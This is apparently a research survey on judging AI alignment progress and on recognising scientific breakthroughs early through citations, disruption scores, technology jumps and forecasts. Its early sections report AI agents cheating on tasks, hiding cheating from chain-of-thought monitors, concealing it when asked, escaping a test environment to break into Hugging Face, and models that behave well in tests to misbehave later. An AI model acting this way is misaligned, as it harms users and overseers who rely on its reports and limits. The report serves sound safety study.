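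There may also have been a price. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 points. The models' ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, but if a rise and a fall were equally likely, ten falls out of ten would happen about once in a thousand tries. (The true odds are less extreme, since some of the cases used the same starting model.)

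The part most relevant to Leike's plan used a weaker model to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Trained with Sonnet's best solution, a set of about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent on the audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for so little data. But the two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, so Sonnet 5 was barely weaker than the model it was training.

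A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent had only rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Pfau warned about this arrangement, because a monitor may overlook whatever the agents overlook when both run on the same model. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning, where Hubinger expects the worst trouble.

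### How the January claim has fared

By December 2026 an outside company, Gray Swan, had measurements that partly support Leike. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 20 models the same 25 private scenarios and records how often an agent cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent asked to free some disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 at 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs.

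The wide spread suggests that low rates are achievable but do not come automatically with more capable models. Even these low rates are high for important work, since an agent that cheated in 0.8 percent of a million tasks would cheat 8,000 times. Results also depend on the test. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a British government test of hacking skills had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

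That month, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. The article also reports that a British evaluation in August found agents taking unauthorised actions online.

In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, drew a gloomier conclusion from the year than Leike had in January. He published the essay in September, at about the same time as OpenAI described how AI was speeding up the company's research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Pachocki believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding its models at full speed for much longer. He acknowledged progress, and called Astra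 significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Pachocki considers the central difficulty to be generalisation, or whether a model applies the values it learned in training to new kinds of situations. The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept to a rule against tricking people but ignored the spirit of other rules. He wrote that there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation and that one is unlikely soon without the help of more powerful AI. Leike's simple fixes therefore lack an explanation that would let anyone predict where they will stop working.

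Without a theory, researchers rely on watching the models. OpenAI's main method is to read the model's chain of thought while rewarding only the final result, so that training gives the model no reason to hide anything in its reasoning. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and the company must supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

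Google examined a small training run that did put pressure on the reasoning, because the scoring system could see the model's chain of thought. The model's use of words associated with cheating fell by 61 percent, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). The share of cheating that it did not mention in its reasoning grew from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a similar run where the scoring system could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

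The run was small and not part of any product, but it shows that a fix can improve the measurement while making the behaviour worse. The researchers noticed this only because they could also inspect the solutions for signs of cheating. If the solutions had been too complex to inspect, the 61 percent fall would have looked like evidence that the fix worked.

Leike's plan also needs models that are good at research, and the evidence that current models are is mixed. The agents in both of Anthropic's experiments did well on problems where a program could score each attempt. Anthropic warned that the first experiment did not make its models general-purpose alignment scientists, because the researchers had deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. Google reported in October that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with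 people still involved, but was not significantly speeding up the overall process.

### What would change their minds

Hubinger comes closest to naming a decisive kind of evidence. He suspects that the best evidence for a training method will have to come from trying it beforehand on model organisms, which are models deliberately made misaligned. In an audit of such a model, one team plants a flaw and another tries to find it without being told what it is. Because the first team knows what the flaw is, it can tell whether the audit missed it, even when the model's ordinary behaviour looks perfect. The test is adaptive if the first team designs the flaw to escape that particular audit. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) listed model-organism trials among the checks on whether deception could have distorted its alignment audit.

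Like the pulses of known energy that Joseph Weber's critics fed into their detectors, planted flaws are a good test only if they resemble what would arise naturally, and nobody has yet seen the natural kind of flaw that Hubinger fears most. Even finding 20 planted flaws out of 20 doesn't rule out a miss rate of about 14 percent, because an audit with that rate would still find all 20 about 5 percent of the time.

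Hubinger also wants better interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. A more capable model can probably act more convincingly in a test, but it is less clear that it can do so without thinking about the act. He would use model organisms whose flaws show only on the inside to test whether researchers can detect and remove those flaws.

Barak says he would be more pessimistic if models began to scheme, because he thinks it would then become hard even to measure their alignment. He considers it perhaps the best news in AI safety that models do not scheme or collude very much, since this lets researchers use some models to monitor others.

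In his essay, Leike names no finding that would make him give up his optimism. His argument implies some candidates, such as misbehaviour that returns after simple fixes or an automated researcher whose work people cannot follow, but he does not say how serious either would have to be. Pachocki wants shared safety standards that companies must meet before they continue, but does not say what a model would have to score. Neither describes a result on today's models that would convince both optimists and pessimists that people can align a system much more capable than themselves. In autumn 2026, Cheng pointed out that Anthropic's public safety roadmap, which sets out some of the company's highest-priority goals, had no goal for alignment.

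## Can breakthroughs be recognised early? Studies of many cases

People remember the Wright brothers' aeroplane, Fermi's pile and AlexNet because they worked. Famous cases are a good source of ideas about how to recognise a breakthrough but a poor test of them, because whoever picks the cases already knows how they ended. Suppose a historian finds that experts scoffed at eight of ten famous breakthroughs. If experts also scoffed at eight in ten of the claims that came to nothing, scoffing doesn't help distinguish breakthroughs from failures, and the historian can't discover this by studying only the successes.

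Researchers also use hindsight to decide which results count as breakthroughs. In *Identifying potential 'breakthrough' publications using refined citation analyses*, Schneider and Costas (2015) found no precise definition of a breakthrough that researchers agree on. Most studies start from work that has already won prizes or praise, then look for what it had in common.

A fairer study would start with a large set of results, most of them forgotten, and apply a rule that uses only what people could have known at the time. It would count both the breakthroughs the rule missed and the ordinary results it flagged. Several groups have come fairly close to this, usually with citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones.

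### The first three years of citations

In *Searching for new breakthroughs in science*, Winnink, Tijssen and van Raan ran five algorithms on 2,715,651 papers from 1990 to 1994. They kept the 10% of papers in each field that others cited most in the first two years, then searched these for unusual patterns over two to three years. They did this twice, defining fields once by journal and once by which papers cite each other.

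| What the algorithm looks for | Papers flagged, fields by journal | Papers flagged, fields by citation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research that applied researchers quickly cite | 264 | 60 |
| Citations from unusually many fields | 1,276 | 13,477 |
| A rush of new researchers citing the paper | 3,544 | 3,544 |
| Early citations almost all from a small group around the discoverers | 577 | 674 |
| A tight knot of papers citing the discovery and each other | 19 | 8 |
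| Any of the five | 4,946 | 15,074 |

Eight Nobel Prizes rested on work published in those years, and the algorithms flagged at least one of the founding papers for five of them. That is far better than chance, since even the longer list contains only 0.6 percent of the papers. But even if each list contained all five discoveries, there would be only one for every 1,000 papers on the shorter list and one for every 3,000 on the longer. Some of the other flagged papers may be breakthroughs that never won a Nobel Prize. Nobody has read them all to find out, and Winnink and colleagues say only experts in each subject could decide.

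The algorithms also identified all 11 eligible papers on *Nature*'s list of the hundred most cited papers ever. This is less impressive, because a method that looks for papers that are heavily cited early should also find papers that are heavily cited later. Schneider and Costas warn of the same circularity when researchers use citations to predict prizes.

The thresholds came from successes too. For example, a paper passes the third test if at least 52 new researchers cite it between the end of its first year and the end of its third, because 52 did so for the 2004 paper on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Winnink and colleagues did not use failures to set any threshold, and did not study papers that look like breakthroughs early on but later prove wrong. They give Pons and Fleischmann's cold fusion paper as an example of such a paper.

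Reports of tools that predict important papers often leave out the false alarms. Times Higher Education's *Artificial intelligence tool predicts ‘seminal’ research* (2021) describes a program called Delphi that learned from almost 1.7 million biotechnology papers and picked out 19 of 20 seminal ones. A program that flagged every paper would have found all 20, so the figure means little without the number of other papers Delphi flagged.

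### How a disruption score works

A paper can attract many citations by adding to an established line of work or by replacing it. The disruption score is meant to tell these apart. It rests on the idea that after a disruptive paper, researchers stop citing what came before. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak disruption in scientific careers* gives the formula:

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both, and nₖ is the number that cite only the references. If these are 60, 20 and 20, then D = (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the paper has drawn attention away from the work it cites.

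The formula works badly when two groups make the same discovery. Suppose group A publishes first, and group B's paper a few weeks later cites A's. Of 100 later papers, 90 cite both, 5 cite only A's and 5 cite only B's, and none cites anything older. A's paper scores 1 because no later paper cites its references. But B's references include A's paper, so B's paper scores (5 − 90) / 100 = −0.85. B's citation of A makes the same discovery look highly disruptive in one paper and the opposite in the other.

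Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) proposed a different measure in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, which *Science Advances* published in April 2026. According to Physics World, they used 55 million papers published between 1893 and 2019. A machine-learning program gives each paper two positions on a kind of map, one based on the work it builds on and the other on the work it inspires. The further apart the two positions are, the more disruptive the paper. A single citation between rival papers hardly moves either position. The real cases they discuss include the J/psi particle, which two groups reported in 1974.

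Kim and colleagues tested the measure on 302 papers behind Nobel Prizes, and it separated them from other papers better than the older score did. It is still of limited use for finding the next such paper. Even if all 302 ranked in the top 1 percent, about 550,000 other papers would rank there too. The measure also depends on the work that a paper inspires, which doesn't exist when the paper comes out, so it is better suited to writing the history of a field than to judging a new manuscript.

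### Papers that slept for decades

Some important papers attract no attention for years, so any method based on early citations will miss them. Researchers call them sleeping beauties. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured how common they are among 22 million papers. Their "beauty coefficient" compares a paper's citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its best year:

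B = sum, over each year up to the peak, of (line − citations) / (citations, or 1 if there are none)

A paper that nobody cites for ten years and that then receives 20 citations in its peak year has a B of 90. The line rises by 2 a year while the paper's citations stay at 0, so the yearly gaps add up to 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. A paper whose citations rise by 2 a year follows the line exactly and has a B of 0.

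Most papers score low, but Ke and colleagues found that scores range continuously from ordinary papers to sleepers. A physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722 because few people cited it until 1994. When Ke and colleagues randomly shuffled the citations among physics papers, no paper scored above 30, so chance does not explain the long delays. Many sleepers began to attract many citations more than 50 years after publication, and the most extreme ones often became important in a different field. One was the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on a paradox in quantum mechanics, so a famous author doesn't guarantee early notice.

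Long delays in recognition seem to be uncommon among the most celebrated work. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* examined 133 key papers behind Nobel Prizes and classed seven of them, about 5 percent, as sleeping beauties, which had received little attention for almost 20 years on average. Winnink and colleagues likewise found that, of the papers that stand out at some point in their first ten years, about 92 percent already do so in the first year.

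Both figures leave out the papers that are still asleep. In the citation record, an important paper that nobody has noticed looks the same as an unimportant one. Waiting doesn't help much either, because the chance that a deep sleeper wakes falls rapidly the longer it has slept, a finding that *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) repeats from earlier work.

### Topics that draw a crowd

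Another approach is to follow whole topics instead of single papers. Davis, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research*, report a pattern that appears up to twelve years before a breakthrough. Kris Willis, a co-author and former official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, says it appears five years ahead on average. The NIH has built a tool based on this work that scans more than 35 million publications.

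Davis and colleagues sorted the papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, into about 50,000 topics, based on which papers tend to be cited together. They chose 21 breakthroughs that had won major prizes and repeated the sorting for each earlier year, using only papers that existed by then. Townson (2026), in *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?*, reports that the best single sign of a coming breakthrough was a high share of new papers in the topic. Influential papers and mergers with other topics also helped to predict breakthroughs. Journal prestige did not, since its average was higher for 135 comparison topics than for the breakthrough topics.

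Willis reports in *Making Our Own Luck* that, when tested, the model gave 18 signals for 1994 to 1997, and 17 of them were followed by a breakthrough. The exception was a class of painkillers that includes Vioxx, which its maker withdrew after researchers linked it to heart problems. Experts had been enthusiastic about these drugs too.

Seventeen out of 18 is a remarkable score, and the model gives only four or five signals a year, few enough for experts to look into. But the sample is small, and a method that was right 76 percent of the time would do at least this well in about one such test out of twenty. The people who judged the 17 successes also knew which topics the model had flagged. Willis counts as a success a set of questionnaires on the quality of life of people with HIV, though she admits that she and her colleagues found no significant recognition for the people who developed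 them. The questionnaires may well deserve to be counted, but a judge who didn't know the model had flagged them might have scored them differently. Willis also accepts that the model may miss some breakthroughs.

The five years' notice depends on what counts as the discovery. Willis's main example is leptin, a hormone that controls appetite. Jeffrey Friedman's group identified the gene in 1994, three papers showed in 1995 what the hormone does, and the signal appeared in the data for 1996. Friedman shared a Lasker Award, a leading prize in medicine, in 2010. The signal therefore came fourteen years before the prize but after the discovery. Willis thinks it arises because scientists "vote with their feet" when they see a promising advance. If so, the model detects advances that specialists have already recognised, which is useful to a funder outside the field but adds little to what the specialists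 know.

Willis proposes a better test. A funder would list every signal from 2018 to 2023, about 30 topics, then choose half at random and support them for ten years, at perhaps $300 million a year. The other half would show what happens without the money. Because the funder would fix the list before knowing the outcomes, nobody could drop the failures. But once the signal brought in grants, researchers would have a reason to imitate it.

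### Ten large jumps

Citations provide little information about machines. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked instead at how suddenly technologies improve. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, someone reaches 800. That is 100 years' worth of progress in 5 years, so the jump came 95 years early. The group called a jump large if it amounted to at least 100 years of progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

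It examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, around 2650 BC
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile, in 1957
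- the yttrium superconductor of 1987

About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump, but this overstates how common they are. The search began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, many from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019), and people are more likely to remember and suggest technologies that did jump. The group treats its figure as a loose upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate check of 50 technologies, found 12 with big jumps and estimated that about 4 of the 50, or 8 percent, would meet the stricter standard. Its author thinks even that might be too high.

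The size of a jump is a poor guide to whether it will lead to further progress. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss and had no larger successor for some forty years. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that even if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could have crossed the Atlantic, its top speed of about 30 miles per hour was only six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners. Aeroplanes then improved for sixteen years before they had the range to cross, so the transatlantic speed record rose by all of that progress at once. AlexNet's error rate was less than ten years ahead of the trend, though there were only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with.

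A jump can also come after the result that ought to change minds. Bednorz and Müller's superconductor of 1986 was 26 years ahead of the trend, while the yttrium compound that followed was 140 years ahead. The 1986 result surprised theorists more, and it showed other laboratories where to look. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram, but that trend did not change in 1939, when physicists found that fission releases more than one neutron.

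### Asking AI models to forecast

A reader who knew the whole scientific literature might do better than any single measure. Wu, Lu and colleagues tested this on six AI models in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (May 2026), using 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026. The scores below are for results that appeared after each model's training data ended.

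The models were good at predicting which method researchers would use. Given a problem and four possible methods, GPT-5.4 chose the right one 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. But the models did only about as well as chance at predicting whether a stated result would appear by a given date. GPT-5.4 scored 49.1 percent and the best model 52.6, where guessing would score 50. That is the fairer comparison because Wu and colleagues adjusted the models' scores for any leaning towards yes or no, though they point out that always answering no would have scored 57 percent. The models' predicted dates were also too late, by a median of 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for the older GPT-4o.

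People did better in a smaller test on 100 advances in AI. With the same background material, they answered 73 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5 percent for GPT-4o. But the advances had already happened, so some people may have partly remembered them despite instructions to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o also had the oldest training data of the six models, and stronger models have since replaced all of them.

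The yes-or-no questions were also very narrow. One asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain type of drug strengthens the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no because such a specific finding seemed unlikely, but the finding appeared that month. In the false version of the question, the drug did not strengthen the painkillers. Choosing between the two versions means guessing the result of one experiment, and someone who rightly believes that safer painkillers are within reach could easily guess wrong. GPT-5.4 also did only slightly better on results from before its training data ended, so poor foresight doesn't fully explain its low score.

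### Attention and solvability

Citations show only what researchers pay attention to. Researchers cite a paper because it is useful, because it is fashionable, or because they think it is wrong. A burst of citations is fair evidence that specialists believe something has changed, but it can't show whether the problem has become tractable.

Some of the best evidence that a problem could be solved was missing from the citation record at the time. The Wright brothers had not published their wind tunnel tables when they flew, and Fermi's measurements of k were secret, so even someone who had read all the published literature would have missed both. Disruption is also distinct from solvability, because a field can make a problem solvable by extending old methods, and a new theory can replace its predecessors without solving any practical problem.

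*Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* addresses the question more directly because it predicts which disease topics will produce approved drugs, and an approved drug shows that somebody solved at least part of a problem. The signs it uses include sudden growth in a topic, many review articles and citations from clinical papers. Many of these signs appear 13 or more years ahead, before mid-stage trials begin. However, generous funding for a disease could produce both more papers and more drugs, so the method may partly be detecting how much effort the disease receives. The predictions would still help an investor choose a topic, but they would not show which neglected diseases could be cured if somebody tried.

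To study solvability directly, researchers would need a list of open problems drawn up in advance, including those that stayed unsolved, and a record of which results experts found encouraging as work progressed. Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems is a partial example for mathematics. It lists both solved and unsolved problems, although OpenAI discovered in 2025 that some of those marked open had already been solved.

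## How far earlier technologies are a guide to AI research

Without such a record, people who argue about the future of AI usually reason from a few famous inventions, and the same invention can support opposite conclusions. Some writers cite Enrico Fermi to show that experts can't see a breakthrough coming, while others cite him to show that experts should understand a technology before they scale it up.

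### No fire alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the study of AI alignment, wrote an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. Some people proposed waiting for a clear sign that AGI was close before starting work on its safety. Yudkowsky argued that there would never be a sign that everybody accepted.

Yudkowsky's examples were Wilbur Wright, who thought in 1901 that flight was fifty years away, and Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 gave a chain reaction a ten percent chance. He argued that if they could not foresee success two or three years before they achieved it, people who knew less could not either. He thought that a researcher who says "fifty years" usually means "I don't see how to do it", and that not seeing how feels the same two years before a success as fifty years before.

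Yudkowsky's fire alarm analogy draws on a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with only 10 percent for those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs, but no shared signal of this kind.

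He had also questioned a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off. He asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said scoring 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score then was between 50 and 60 percent, and within months a program reached about 70.

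The Fermi example is weaker than it looks, because Fermi gave his ten percent estimate weeks before the first relevant experiment, and by the last few months both he and the Wrights expected to succeed. Yudkowsky accepts this in Fermi's case. These cases therefore support a narrower claim, that the knowledge comes late and only to a few people. Yudkowsky also chose forecasts that were too pessimistic, while Leon Dostert, who in 1954 promised working machine translation within five years, was just as wrong in the other direction. With such cases included, experts' forecasts are still unreliable, but a forecast of "fifty years" is no more a sign of imminent success than a forecast of "five years".

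A forecast can also be reasonable and still look silly afterwards. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. In the same way, if a discovery has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, the average wait is always 50 years, but the chance that it comes within two years is

1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04

An expert who says "fifty years" about each of 25 problems that depend on one unpredictable idea should expect about one of them to be solved within two years. This reasoning doesn't apply to the chain reaction after 1939, because Fermi could see from each new measurement of k, the neutron multiplication factor, how far he still had to go.

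Mathematicians' experience in 2026 is better evidence for Yudkowsky than either of his examples. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch listed his own forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even roughly correct solutions to certain puzzles. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was far too early. In January 2026 he expected to wait another 10 to 20 years, but AI proved it about seven months later. His co-blogger Lance Fortnow admitted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that in 2022 he had thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and had not imagined that within five years it would find the proofs itself. Aaronson (2026) describes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* a dinner the night before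 the news of the Riemann proof. Somebody there asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he advised against being sure of such things any more.

### Counting person-years

Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, with five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. Evan Hubinger uses it in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. If researchers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, he places the problem at the steam engine or below. He thinks it is still very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme, and is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

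A forum post of 2026, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, tries to put numbers on the marks.

| Effort | Person-years | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engines, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 | safety work only |
| Rocketry, 1903 to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | all the work |
| P versus NP, 1971 to now | 3,000–6,000 | the problem and some related theory |
| AI safety, 2001 to now | 3,600–27,000 | safety and alignment, with some theory of how models learn |

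The post concludes that alignment seems harder than making steam engines safe, but probably easier than Apollo, and that researchers are perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the way there.

Most of these figures are rough estimates by language models. For AI safety, the post's author started from one published count of researchers and asked versions of Claude and ChatGPT to adjust it for people the count had left out. One of Claude's answers was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years, and one of ChatGPT's was 12,000 to 26,000. The author found no clear reason for the gap and wondered whether one of the models was deliberately doing the task badly. The published range runs from the lowest figure any model gave to the highest, but all the estimates depend on the same count, so a mistake in that count would affect the whole range.

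The steam figure contains an arithmetical problem. Two thirds of it is the work of boiler inspectors, which the post puts at 10,000 to 20,000 person-years, based on 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years. Those numbers multiply to 22,500 to 67,500 person-years, which would raise the total for steam to between 25,000 and 77,000. The post's original figure could still be right if there were far fewer inspectors for most of the period. The post's main reason for thinking alignment is harder than steam is that 10,000 person-years had made steam engines nearly safe, but on the corrected total, that would be only 13 to 40 percent of the work.

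But inspectors mostly apply rules that others worked out. Excluding their work, inventing and testing the safety measures took 2,600 to 9,500 person-years, and AI safety may already have taken more than that. So whether alignment looks easier or harder than steam in the table depends on whether inspection counts as part of solving the problem.

Better data would not help much, because the comparison depends on another number:

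total effort = effort so far / share of the problem solved

If the 3,600 to 27,000 person-years spent on alignment so far are 10 to 20 percent of the work needed, the total is between 18,000 and 270,000 person-years, well short of Apollo. If they are 1 percent, the total is between 360,000 and 2.7 million, and the top of that range is close to Apollo. Anyone who knew the share would already know roughly how hard alignment is. The post's author estimated 10 to 20 percent by surveying recent progress, which is a sensible way to guess, but counting person-years adds little to that guess.

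### Effort and second chances

A problem can also be difficult for reasons other than the effort it takes. The post gives a guess of 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in total for P versus NP, about the same as for steam safety. P versus NP is near the top of Olah's scale because the missing ideas may be ones that money and extra staff can't produce.

A problem can also be difficult because it allows only one attempt. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* replies to Hubinger with the story of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769. It took him four years, he left out the brakes, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. Earlier steam engines pumped water and stayed in place, so they had not needed brakes. The reply then describes a hypothetical builder of that vehicle who knows that any serious mistake will be fatal. A company might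 likewise align one model and then build a much more capable one on which the same methods fail. The new model could pass the old tests and escape before anyone could fix it.

Readers of the reply objected that Olah's steam engine probably stands for a world in which developers get further attempts. One added that a superintelligent model would probably be a larger version of models that people had already tested, and that the argument did not show that disaster was likely, only that it was possible. The dispute is partly about a label and partly about how likely the old methods are to work on each new generation of models. If there are ten more generations and the methods have a 95 percent chance of working on each, the chance that they work on all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If the chance is 99 percent each time, they have about a 90 percent chance of working on all ten. Even 99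 percent would leave a risk that no airline would accept, and neither side has evidence that could distinguish it from 95 percent.

A crash could have killed the Wrights, so besides testing wings in a wind tunnel, they flew their gliders as kites and stayed low over soft sand when they went up themselves. Some people who work on AI alignment see this caution as the real lesson of Kitty Hawk, and ask what the equivalent of a wind tunnel for AI would be. One candidate is Hubinger's model organisms, which are AI models with a deliberately planted flaw. But unlike a wing, an AI model might behave well in tests in order to misbehave later. The worst fear is that AI systems will behave safely for a long time and then all deliberately cause harm at once.

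### One mark on the scale is moving

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The problem compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products for 20 rows. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps for a table of that size, and Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

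According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that a calculation of the permanent using only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as

2^((log n)^(4/3)) = n^((log n)^(1/3))

if one ignores a constant in the exponent. A practical method takes n², n³ or some other fixed power of n steps. Here the power itself keeps rising, so it eventually passes any fixed value. It rises very slowly, however, and with logarithms to base 2 it reaches 10 only when n is about 10³⁰¹. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the proof settles the conjecture but leaves open how hard the permanent really is.

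Specialists had long treated this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP, but they disagree about how much closer it has brought them. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) raised his confidence that P ≠ NP is true from 95 to 96 percent. His view of whether anyone can prove it changed much more. The following day, after OpenAI had also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". He had never expected proving that this exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

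Fortnow, who knew of the same results, wrote on 3 December in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". His reason is that algebraic calculations may be much weaker than ordinary computer programs. For example, deciding whether some input makes a simple logical formula true is as hard as anything in NP, but the matching algebraic question, whether a calculation ever gives anything but zero, is easy to answer by trying random numbers. A method that proves limits on algebraic calculations therefore need not work on ordinary programs. A reader answered that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months, and that proofs about every possible arrangement of spheres once seemed just as hopeless.

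Fortnow's argument is more specific, since he can say what is missing. But a good account of what is missing doesn't show how long it will take to find, and he and Gasarch have both underestimated AI recently. The disagreement is also a fair example of Yudkowsky's smoke under the door, since two leading specialists saw the same proofs and drew opposite conclusions about what was coming.

Olah's scale uses P ≠ NP as a mark of difficulty, which works only as long as people agree that the problem is nearly out of reach. A proof would make the mark useless without making alignment any easier. Person-years are also becoming a poor measure of difficulty in mathematics, where models now do much of the work and the proof assistant Lean checks it. Alignment research has no equivalent of Lean, so labour from models helps it less. Gasarch asked whether a problem that AI failed to solve for ten years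 must need new ideas. If so, AI's failures would at least provide a measure of difficulty. He thought probably not, because companies might stop trying and AI might still miss some connections between known ideas.

### How well analogies predict

Experiments on forecasting suggest that analogies can help when people use them carefully. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict people's decisions in eight conflicts. Experts working unaided were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. Others listed similar past cases, rated how similar each was and matched its outcome to the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator then used their answers to produce forecasts, 46 percent of which were right. The figure was 60 percent for experts who could think of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest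 one.

The experts' experience may partly explain the 60 percent figure, since they might have forecast better by any method. The figure is also hard to apply to AI, because conflicts are common and their outcomes are known, while nobody has direct experience of controlling a system more capable than its makers.

A fixed procedure doesn't stop people from choosing convenient cases either. Green and Armstrong later compared the alarm over global warming with 26 earlier alarms. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the approach but checked the two cases he knew, including radon gas in homes, which he had worked on. Green and Armstrong had coded the forecasts of harm from radon as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon prevents cancer. A reader noticed that they had counted none of the 26 alarms as accurate, so the procedure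 could only predict another false alarm.

Using several cases helps people see what matters in them. According to Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), people who study one example at a time tend to be reminded of it later by superficial similarities, whereas comparing two examples brings out the structure they share. *Justification of Analogy by Abstraction* (2009) describes a study that shows a related danger. Weaker students kept going back to earlier problems and trying to fit them to the new one, and they did badly when they had to apply what they had learned.

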